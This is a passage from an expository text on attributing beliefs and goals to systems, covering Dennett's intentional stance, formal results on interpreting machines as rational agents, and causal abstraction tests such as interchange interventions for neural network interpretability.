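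People seem to get through many such changes without trouble. A person who cares about her friends doesn't stop caring when she learns that they consist of quantum fields. MIRI suggests that this is because everything people value belongs to their high-level models. Since they don't define their values in terms of atoms, they can keep those values when their ideas about atoms change.

Natural latents help explain when this will work. If temperature is a natural latent over the parts of a room, any new theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related must contain enough information to recover the temperature. De Blanc's agent could then keep its goal if its designers had defined temperature by what the parts of the room have in common instead of by the movement of atoms.

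This doesn't help when the high-level model is wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. A chemist whose goal was to collect a bottle of pure phlogiston would have found nothing in the later theory of oxygen that matched phlogiston. He could have decided that he had really wanted to understand fire or to isolate a new gas, or he could have given up the goal, but the new theory would have given him no basis for choosing among these.

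## Explaining an agent by its beliefs and goals

De Blanc knew what his agent wanted because he had written its goal himself. An observer who meets an animal, or a machine that somebody else built, has to work out its beliefs and goals from the outside. People do this with each other constantly. If a woman at the kerb looks at her watch and then at a bus that is about to leave, a passer-by expects her to run, though he knows nothing about her neurons. He is using an intentional description, an account of behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals and rational choice. (In philosophy, "intentional" describes states that are about something, such as a belief about a bus.)

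Intentional descriptions are so easy to produce that it is hard to say when one is correct. For example, someone can correctly predict that a rock will roll down a hill by saying that it wants to reach the bottom.

### Three schemes and one chess program

Three schemes for describing a mind or machine at different levels are in common use. One, from the vision neuroscientist David Marr, has three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that suits its task, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers its physical parts.

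In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell started from the levels engineers use to describe computers, which run from devices and circuits up to the symbol level, where programs work on data structures. He added a knowledge level on top, where an agent has only goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The agent follows one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

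*Real Patterns* (1991), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, uses the term "stances" because Dennett is interested in how an observer makes predictions. From the physical stance, she predicts what a system will do using the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that the system will work as it should, and from the intentional stance, that it will do what is rational given its beliefs and desires. Predictions from the physical stance are the most reliable, but they usually take far too much calculation.

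Suppose a chess program uses its rook to take an undefended queen. Each scheme offers several explanations:

| Scheme | Level or stance | Why the program takes the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | Computational | Its task is to find moves that help it win, and this is one |
| Marr | Algorithmic | It adds up the value of the pieces in the positions it can reach, and this move scores highest |
| Marr | Implementation | Voltages in the processor change in a certain sequence |
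| Newell | Knowledge | Its goal is to win, and it knows that taking the queen will help |
| Newell | Symbol | Its search procedure, applied to its stored board, selects the move |
| Dennett | Intentional | It wants to win and believes that the queen is undefended |
| Dennett | Design | Its programmers made it play the highest-scoring move, and it is working properly |
| Dennett | Physical | Voltages in the processor change in a certain sequence |

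Marr, Newell and Dennett make different claims about the top level of description. A cash register has a computational level in Marr's sense, because it adds prices and a shop needs their sum, but describing it this way doesn't require crediting it with beliefs. Newell held that the knowledge level is a real feature of some physical systems and not just a point of view. Any object can be described by its mass alone, but only some electronic circuits can be described as logic circuits. Newell thought that having a knowledge level, like having a logic level, is a fact about particular systems. Dennett makes the weaker claim that the intentional stance predicts well, and then asks what that success implies.

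The schemes also differ in how they explain mistakes. Suppose a chess program lets a won game end in a draw because nobody told it that repeating a position three times allows one. In Newell's terms it lacks knowledge, and in Marr's it computes the best move for a slightly different game. Suppose another program runs out of time before it finds a checkmate nine moves away. Marr would say it has the right task but too slow an algorithm. Newell counts everything that follows from an agent's information as part of its knowledge. On his account this program knows about the checkmate, and only the symbol level can explain why the program doesn't play it.

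Newell accepts this odd result because he regards the knowledge level as an approximation. It works well for predicting that a person can find the bedroom in his own house, but poorly for predicting what he will conclude from a new set of axioms after five minutes. It is also incomplete, and more information would not fix that. If two moves both force checkmate, the principle of rationality allows either. Newell's other example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must send her lover through one of two doors, one leading to his death and the other to marriage with her rival. Even a full list of what she knows and wants would not be enough to determine which door she chose.

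On Newell's account, an agent's knowledge need not correspond to any particular structure in the machine. An observer can ask endless questions about one chess position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or could if the bishop moved, and a good program acts as if it knew the answers, though it has not stored them. Newell therefore defines an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to it that makes its actions follow from the principle of rationality. This definition leaves the observer a lot of choice in what to attribute.

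### When a pattern is real

For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example uses printed frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars, and random errors change some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead send "five black bars, except for these dots" and list the exceptions. The list takes about 70 bits if nine dots are wrong, and about 725 if a quarter of them are. If chance has flipped half the dots, the list saves nothing.

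Giving frames arbitrary names, as Funes did with numbers, saves nothing overall. One frame could have a short name, such as "F", but the code has to work for all $2^{900}$ possible frames, so most names would need about 900 bits.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life. A cell keeps its colour if exactly two of its eight neighbours are black, turns or stays black if exactly three are, and is otherwise white. Listing the cells of a 100-by-100 board takes 10,000 bits. Now suppose the board is white except for one glider, a group of five black cells that goes through four shapes and ends each cycle one cell further along a diagonal. If the edges of the board join up, the glider can be in 10,000 positions, face four directions and be in any of four phases. That makes 160,000 possible boards, and

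$$\log_2(10{,}000 \times 4 \times 4) \approx 17.3 \text{ bits}$$

are enough to pick one. A code that also covers every other board needs one extra bit, to show whether a glider or a full listing follows.

The short description can also be used to make predictions. Finding the board 40 steps later from the rule means updating 10,000 cells 40 times, while someone who thinks in terms of gliders just moves the glider ten cells along its diagonal. Her prediction is exact until the glider hits something. An arrangement of cells called an eater, for example, can destroy a glider in four steps. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances into those that destroy a glider and those that don't. The rule for cells has no such exceptions, but nothing moves at that level because each cell stays where it is.

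Mathematicians have shown that gliders, eaters and similar parts in the Game of Life could form a universal computer. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a machine could play chess against itself. To predict its next move from the physical stance, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If she knew which streams of gliders stood for which moves, she could work out White's best move and expect the stream that stands for it. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine.

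Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way this pattern is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required structures in the brain that correspond to particular beliefs. Dennett replies with a second set of frames, which he made by starting from blurred bands and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The result looks much like the printed bars, although no step of the process drew a bar. Similarly, a person's behaviour might fit a neat set of beliefs even if her brain has no corresponding set of structures. This reply shows that the order in behaviour doesn't prove Fodor right, but it doesn't settle what brains are like.

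### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Compression tests how useful an intentional description is. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead ask whether an observer who fully understands how a machine works can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs on which it acts rationally.

Their machine has an internal state $m$ that determines its output $\omega(m)$. When it receives an input $i$, it moves to a new state $m'$, possibly at random. The observer proposes a POMDP, a decision problem with a hidden state, and a map $\psi$ that assigns each machine state a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. The reading is consistent if

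$$\psi(m') = f\bigl(\psi(m),\, \omega(m),\, i\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \omega(m) = \pi^*\bigl(\psi(m)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is Bayes' rule for the proposed problem and $\pi^*$ is its optimal policy. The first equation requires the new state to represent exactly the belief that a Bayesian would have after that action and input. The second requires the output to be the best action for the current belief. Both equations must hold for every state and for every input that the proposed problem allows.

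Biehl and Virgo take their example from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The state of the machine is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the world is bad and not good. One action is risky, gaining 4 in a good world and losing 4 in a bad one. The other is safe, gaining 3 in a good world and nothing in a bad one. The machine takes the risky action whenever $m$ is below 0.1188. (Biehl and Virgo print these payoffs with the opposite signs and call them rewards, but the machine's choices are optimal only if the printed numbers are costs.)

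Suppose $m$ is 0, so that on this reading the machine is certain the world is good. It takes the risky action, after which the world is equally likely to be good or bad. It then receives input 1, which has a probability of 3/5 in a good world and 1/5 in a bad one. Bayes' rule gives the bad world a probability of

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35} = \frac14,$$

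and the machine's own update rule does move it from 0 to 0.25. Since this is above 0.1188, it plays safe next. If it had moved to 0.4 instead, the reading would have failed.

The threshold also makes sense on this reading. If only the next payoff mattered, the risky action would be better whenever $m$ was below 0.2. But a good world stays good 60% of the time after the safe action and only 50% of the time after the risky one, so the agent has reason to be more cautious.

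Biehl and Virgo prove that whenever a reading passes the test, the machine's states follow the correct Bayesian updates and its outputs are optimal for the proposed problem. The example shows that such machines exist. But the test checks only whether the attributed beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true, so the machine might be in a world with no good and bad states. If it receives an input that the proposed problem treats as impossible, the reading doesn't constrain what it does next. The test also excludes any machine that only approximates Bayes' rule, as a bounded reasoner usually must.

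### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

An observer often can't see a system's internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from the system's policy, which gives the probabilities of its actions after every possible sequence of inputs. The paper then pairs this policy with an imagined environment that has a signal for success. An observer may attribute the environment to the system, as its beliefs and goal together, if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding in it at least once. The system never sees the success signal, and the definition doesn't depend on the system's real surroundings.

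An attribution can provably be carried forward in time. If the policy is optimal for an imagined environment now, then after each action and input the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update is Bayesian, except that it also assumes that success has not yet happened.

Suppose an agent's first attempt succeeds nine times in ten and leaves it in room X. If the attempt fails, the agent ends up in room Y, which looks the same. Pulling lever A would bring a second success in X, and pulling lever B would bring a first success in Y. An agent that needs only one success should pull B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. Once the attribution is updated on the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded, it describes the agent as certain that it is in Y.

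McGregor and colleagues also show that one can always rewrite the imagined environment so that success happens at most once, and then use ordinary Bayesian updating. Under this second attribution, the agent is 90% sure that it is in X and pulls B because nothing it does in X matters any more. The two attributions predict exactly the same actions but assign the agent very different beliefs about where it is.

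Their other main result is that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some imagined environment. Any deterministic policy is the single best one in an environment that gives a 1/2 chance of success after each action, as long as every action so far has been the one the policy prescribes. After any other action, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, whereas one that first departs from it at the third action has only two chances and succeeds with probability 3/4. Conversely, a policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it, so it can't be the only best policy.

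The result changes for agents with limited memory. In a simplified version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver needs to take the second of two exits that look alike, but can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p = 1/2$. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this case in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), to show that a random policy can be the single best one for an agent without memory. The beliefs attributed to the agent then need not update in the Bayesian way.

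### The objection that interpretation is too cheap

These theorems support a serious objection. If every deterministic system is perfectly rational for some combination of beliefs and goals, calling a system rational seems to add nothing to a record of what it does. In the reward-based version, an agent that gets zero reward whatever happens can't do better or worse, so any behaviour is optimal for it.

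In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that almost any object can be read as running almost any program. For example, a simple program without inputs might alternate between states A and B for seven minutes, while a rock's exact physical state is slightly different in each minute. If we define "A" as the rock's state in minute 1, 3, 5 or 7, and "B" as its state in minute 2, 4 or 6, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. The same method works for any other program of this kind, so if having beliefs only required running the right program, rocks would have beliefs.

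One can reply to Putnam by measuring how long the interpretation is. His definitions need a new entry for every minute, and their writer must know in advance what the program will do. They compress nothing, like a code with a separate name for each frame. By contrast, a single fixed list matching glider streams to moves would work for every game that the chess computer in the Game of Life might play.

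Any system can be described as having the goal of doing exactly what it does, but that goal can take many bits to state. Suppose that at each of ten steps a system chooses between two actions and then receives one of two readings. A policy that responds to the readings has to specify an action for every possible sequence of past readings. There are $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 512 = 1{,}023$ such sequences, so stating the goal action by action takes 1,023 bits. If the system is a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is much shorter.

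The rule "it turns on the heater below 20 degrees" describes a thermostat's behaviour briefly without mentioning wants. Being able to compress the behaviour this way is evidence that it has a pattern, but not that the pattern is one of beliefs and goals. Describing a system by its beliefs and goals has an advantage only when that description is much shorter than the best alternative, as it is for a chess program whose moves an observer can often predict without reading the code. A thermostat and a chess program therefore differ only in degree. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions and so leaves out this part of Dennett's idea.

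Another reply is that a good interpretation should work in new circumstances. Putnam's definitions imply nothing about the rock's eighth minute, or about what would have happened if someone had kicked it. An observer who has watched a chess program play a hundred games can predict a good deal about the next one, even if the opponent tries something new.

This answers Putnam, but not the theorem of McGregor and colleagues. The policy in their theorem already specifies how the system would respond to every input, so a goal constructed to fit that policy also fits all new circumstances. But nobody could have found that goal without first knowing the whole policy, so an observer who has seen only a hundred games can't use it to predict the next one.

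Another option is to restrict which interpretations are allowed. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to follow Bayes' rule, but any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input can meet this requirement, whatever it does. The machine can be interpreted as having beliefs about a hidden world that is a copy of itself. This world supplies random inputs, changes state exactly as the machine does, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the machine produces its usual output for that state. Under this interpretation, the machine always knows the hidden state and always acts optimally.

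To exclude such readings, an observer has to restrict what the beliefs can be about, for example to the positions of the chess pieces. Newell's account includes such a restriction, because he takes knowledge to be about surroundings that the observer can also examine. In a footnote, he says that a theory "abandons the enterprise" if it gives the agent preferences that directly dictate every choice, because knowledge of the task then no longer connects the agent's actions to its goals. However, the restriction can also exclude agents whose beliefs are badly wrong, and Biehl and Virgo wanted to allow such agents.

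The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the existence of an intentional description as evidence that a system has beliefs. It is much weaker when an observer wrote the description down beforehand and it then predicted the system's behaviour well. Dennett makes the same point about astrology, which also finds elaborate patterns in events. People have become rich "only by selling the patterns to others", not by betting on them.

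### When two intentional descriptions fit equally well

Even under a strict test, different descriptions of an agent's beliefs and goals may predict what it does equally well. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each have an intentional description of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but not all. Suppose they each make 1,000 predictions about her. They agree and are right 850 times, and agree and are wrong 50 times. In the other 100 cases they disagree, and each is right in half of them. Both are right 900 times in total, and either could make money by betting on what Ella will do.

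If they could tell in advance which of them would be right, they could combine their descriptions into a better one. Dennett claims that there need not be any way to tell. Each would treat his own failures as noise, and there would be no further fact about which description gave Ella's real beliefs. Dennett thinks this could be true even if they disagreed about whether she would kill herself. A close look at her brain just beforehand might show what she was about to do, but that would mean giving up the intentional stance for a lower-level description.

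The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that several interpretations could fit one person, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. The two attributions for the agent in room X or Y resemble these scales in one respect, because they always predict the same behaviour. Davidson's comparison doesn't apply to Brown and Jones's interpretations of Ella, because Brown and Jones disagree about what she will do.

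Dennett shows only that such ties are possible. In practice, observers can usually gather more evidence, which may favour one description. A chess program that keeps losing to a child could be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to let the child win. A few games against a grandmaster would help to decide, because a program that loses to children on purpose might play much better against a grandmaster. The tie between the two attributions for the agent in room X or Y is harder to break, because no experiment on its behaviour could separate them.

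### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the observer's choices go deeper than which beliefs and goals to attribute. They start from a common definition on which an agent has four properties, and argue that an observer can't establish any of them without a prior commitment:

| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
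|---|---|---|
| A boundary between it and its surroundings | Where to draw the line | A person feeling her way with a stick, which could be part of her or part of the world |
| Being the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to use | A falling wall, which a wrecking ball has hit |
| A goal | What counts as really having one | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees, as if that were its aim |
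| Adapting to its inputs | Which changes of behaviour count | A fixed rule from inputs to actions, which varies its actions but never changes itself |

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame. So the thermostat can be an agent in one frame but not in another, without either observer being wrong.

The argument draws on earlier results for several of the properties. For example, other researchers had shown that a learning system's optimal policy can depend on whether the boundary includes its whole neural network or only the last few layers. But Abel and colleagues present the overall argument as philosophical, and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Some frames lead to different conclusions about a system, but that doesn't show that all frames are equally good. Abel and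 colleagues call the choices arbitrary, yet they suggest that a frame's power to predict or explain might be a reason to prefer it, which would bring back Dennett's test.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency depend on the observer's perspective, so it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. But being relative doesn't by itself stop a property from being objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to her train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective. Physics, however, has an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. Without one, two observers who disagree about a thermostat's agency can't yet show that they are describing the same facts.

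The 2026 paper proposes looking instead at how a system processes information. It distinguishes three ordered classes of processing and holds that only systems capable of the highest have genuine agency. This would reduce the observer's freedom to choose a goal but not eliminate it, because the proposal begins with a system that takes in external information through its senses, and someone still has to decide where the system's boundary lies.

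## When a high-level account matches the mechanism

Suppose a machine adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and never makes a mistake. One engineer thinks it adds $a$ and $b$ first, then adds $c$. Another thinks it adds $b$ and $c$ first, then adds $a$. The two accounts are equally short, and both predict every answer the machine gives, so we can't choose between them by how well they predict or compress its answers. If the machine computes only one intermediate sum, at least one of the engineers is wrong about how it works.

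When accounts of a system disagree, finding out which is wrong requires changing something inside the system and seeing what happens to its answer. Causal abstraction defines a high-level account as correct if the effects of interventions on it match those of corresponding interventions on the detailed system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accordingly treat explaining a computation as a kind of causal explanation, which must show what would have happened if things had been different.

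### Intervening at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for calculating some of them from others. The first engineer's model has three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, an intermediate variable $S = a + b$, and an output $S + c$. We intervene on a variable by setting its value directly, overriding its rule, and recalculating the variables that depend on it. If $c$ is 3 and we set $S$ to 10, the output is 13 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

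A map $\tau$ translates detailed states of the machine into values of the high-level variables. Let $M_i(x)$ be the machine's state when it receives input $x$ and we make an intervention $i$ on its parts. Let $H_j$ be the high-level model under the corresponding intervention $j$. The account is correct if

$$\tau\bigl(M_i(x)\bigr) = H_j\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

for every input and every intervention that the high-level model allows. In words, intervening on the machine and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening on the summary. The soundness test for delivery plans had a similar form, but it concerned actions that the agent could take. Here, a tester sets variables that the machine would normally set itself.

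In a strict version called constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own part of the machine, and these parts don't overlap. The machine's wiring can still be much denser than the high-level model. Every part might receive all three numbers, for example, even though $S$ depends on only two of them.

In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a mathematical account of when two causal models are consistent with each other, which later work built on. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits the first formal definition of causal abstraction to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, whose paper *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a series of increasingly strict definitions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxed the requirement of an exact match, so a model in which every delivery takes 30 minutes could be acceptable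 even if one trip took 31. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large neural networks as aiming for this approximate kind of abstraction.

### Swapping one part of an addition network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the theory to neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. The paper's introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that some group of neurons holds $a+b$.

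An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by replacing the activations of one part of the network with those it had for a different input. The tester first runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations of the chosen neurons, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), inserts the recorded activations in the same place, and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

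An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding number in (1, 2, 3), so swapping the sum of any two of them adds 6. A part that held $b+c$ would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a more informative pair, inserting activations from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5). The output should now be 14, and a different output gives a clue about what the part really holds:

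| Output after the swap | What the part could hold |
|---|---|
| 9 | Nothing that affects the output |
| 10 | $c$ |
| 11 | $b$ |
| 12 | $a$, or $b+c$ |
| 13 | $a+c$ |
| 14 | $a+b$ |
| 15 | $a+b+c$ |

If the output is 12, another swap can show whether the part holds $a$ or $b+c$. Inserting activations from (4, 5, 5) would give 12 if the part held $a$ and 11 if it held $b+c$.

A failed test shows that these neurons don't play the role of $a+b$. Other neurons might, so the tester has to search for them among the enormous number of possible groups in a large network. If she finds one group that passes for every pair of inputs, and another that does the same for $c$, then according to Geiger and colleagues the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, so there are a million pairs to test for each variable.

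Passing the test shows more than a probe can. A probe is a second model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. It may find information that the network never uses, just as a driver can read the fuel level from a car's gauge even though moving the needle doesn't affect the engine.

### Scoring partial matches

Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of how faithful an account is.

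A network can do its task perfectly and still have a low IIA. Suppose the network gets every sum right by adding $b$ and $c$ first, and the tester swaps the part that holds $b+c$, thinking that it holds $a+b$. Writing $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$ for the numbers in the other input, the network outputs $a+b'+c'$ where the hypothesis predicts $a'+b'+c$. These are equal only if $a-c = a'-c'$, as with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). This happens for 6.7% of pairs of inputs with random digits, so the network's IIA for this hypothesis is 6.7%.

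A single figure can also hide where an account fails. An IIA of 90% might mean that errors are scattered, or that the network works differently whenever $c$ is 0. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the inputs into regions where a hypothesis works and regions where it doesn't, then looks for what distinguishes them. In a simple logic task, repeating this procedure produced a correct hypothesis from scratch.

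Even an IIA of 100% on a sample doesn't prove an exact match. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a high IIA supports an account only for the pairs the researchers tested. Interchange interventions insert only activations that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks than allowing every possible value. Setting a neuron to a million might cause strange behaviour without revealing anything about how the network normally works.

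### Variables spread over several neurons

A network may use a variable without having a separate group of neurons for it. Suppose one neuron holds $a+b$, another holds $a+b+2c$, and the output is their average. For the input $(a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3)$, the neurons hold 3 and 9, and the output is 6. If we replace the 3 with 9, the first neuron's value for (4, 5, 6), the output is 9. It would be 12 if $a+b$ had changed in both neurons, but the second neuron still contains the old value.

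The test succeeds if the tester describes the two neurons differently. Half the difference between their values is $c$. If she changes $a+b$ to 9 while keeping $c$ at 3, the neurons must hold 9 and 15, and the output is 12.

A reversible change of description like this is called an alignment map. The tester uses the map to convert the activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate, and converts the result back. In distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts the map until the swaps give the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers have mostly used linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

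### When any algorithm matches any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the test becomes trivial. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
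- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task passes all possible interchange interventions with some alignment map. Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable and prove, for example, that untrained transformers, the type of network used for language models, almost certainly keep different inputs distinct if one ignores rounding.

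The addition network shows roughly why the theorem holds. Different inputs produce different activations, so each layer contains enough information to work out $a$, $b$ and $c$, however scrambled it is. A complicated enough map can therefore calculate $a+b$, put it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. When the tester swaps that coordinate, the map converts the result back into activations, and it can be defined so that those activations produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Another map would do the same for $b+c$, so both engineers would pass. Putnam's reading of a program into a rock relies on the same freedom to define the correspondence.

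The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn one. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output whether both pairs matched or neither did, as opposed to only one matching. With linear maps, the IIA for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. More powerful maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. Even when the network was untrained, with random weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% for an algorithm that checks both pairs.

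They also tested the Pythia language models on texts that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Inserting its value from a text with the names in the opposite order should change the answer to "Kristi".

The maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, and the two smallest never learned it. An untrained model doesn't use the order of the names to choose an answer, so its perfect score comes from the map.

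The learned maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four items before comparing anything, the IIA stayed near 50% even with a powerful map. Sutter and colleagues suspect the map was still too small. A real experiment may therefore rule out some hypotheses even when the theorem implies that a suitable map exists.

### Limiting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, as one would hope from a good test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses a linear map and cites the 2025 result that more flexible maps weaken the evidence.

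The limit is hard to justify. There is evidence that networks store some variables in non-linear ways, such as arranging the days of the week around a circle. A tester who allows only linear maps may miss such variables, but if she also allows non-linear maps, she may find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

A linear map can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose one neuron in an addition network holds $a+b+c$, which the output copies, and another holds $a+b-c$ and affects nothing. Half the sum of the two neurons is $a+b$, and half their difference is $c$. For inputs (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 6 and 0. If the tester sets $a+b$ to 9 and keeps $c$ at 3, the neurons change to 12 and 6, and the output is 12.

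The same map works for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first has an IIA of 100%. But the network adds all three numbers in a single step, and removing the idle neuron would not change any answer. The map uses information from the idle neuron to change the neuron that determines the output.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen in real language models. A parasite feature combines two directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that the network doesn't normally connect. One distinguishes two kinds of input, and the other changes the output. The paper proves that a linear map can make such a combination pass the test whenever the two kinds of input are far enough apart compared with the variation within each kind. Under stricter conditions, the same is true of rotations, the more limited maps that distributed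 alignment search usually uses.

They first chose a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to decide whether the verb is singular or plural. Such a model would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English does this, but a slightly extended rotation made it look as if a Pythia model did.

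Their other case tests a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that the language model Llama 3.1 8B carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens when it adds 27 and 64. If so, replacing this carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the extended map produced the predicted changes with high accuracy. When the researchers then removed the two directions that the map used, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average.

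This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on those directions to add, though networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. It doesn't show that the model never carries a 1, because it might represent the carry in a non-linear way.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had defended causal abstraction against an earlier version of this problem in 2024. They argued that using directions with no effect on the output doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading, since a network may spread a real variable over active and inactive directions. Their argument is reasonable for some networks, but it fails for the example with the idle neuron, because the output there never depends on $a+b$ separately from $c$. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs evidence about how the network works when nobody intervenes, such as the effect of removing a part.

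### New inputs and the cost of a complicated map

Another reply is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. The map in the proof relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names, the IIA was low. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, however, because the maps in their main experiments worked on new examples of the same kind.

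*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises the related problem that an account can match a system on one set of inputs but fail on a larger set. A tester therefore always has to assume something about the inputs she hasn't tried. Even a match on every input wouldn't expose the idle neuron, because its map works for any three numbers.

A tester can also count a map's complexity against it, much as Dennett counts the length of a description. In the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached this only later. One would expect this if the map has to do most of the computation at first and the network does more of it as it learns.

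Researchers have not agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. A tester might have to choose between an account with an IIA of 90% under a linear map and one with 99% under a four-layer map. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice, because a complex probe can learn a task itself. Sutter and colleagues say the probing researchers never settled the question.

One partial solution is to run the same search on an untrained network and count only the improvement over its score. A perfect IIA for the names task would then not support the account if the same kind of map also scored 100% before training. This control might not detect a parasite feature, since training may create the directions that the feature combines. A convincing case for an account therefore needs a simple map, success on new kinds of input, and evidence that the network normally uses the part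 in question.

### Which everyday abstractions fit

The definition also applies outside neural networks. It requires every detailed way of making a high-level change to have the same high-level effects, and many familiar descriptions don't meet this condition:

| Description | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wires in a computer chip carry 0s and 1s | Yes, at normal voltages | All the voltages that count as 1 have the same effect on later 0s and 1s |
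| A thermostat's dial sets the room's temperature | Only once the room has settled | A minute after someone turns the dial, the room may still be at the old temperature |
| Total cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease | No | The effect of raising the total depends on which kind of cholesterol rises |
| A gas has a temperature and a pressure | Not as a constructive abstraction | Both depend on the same molecules, so they can't have separate parts |

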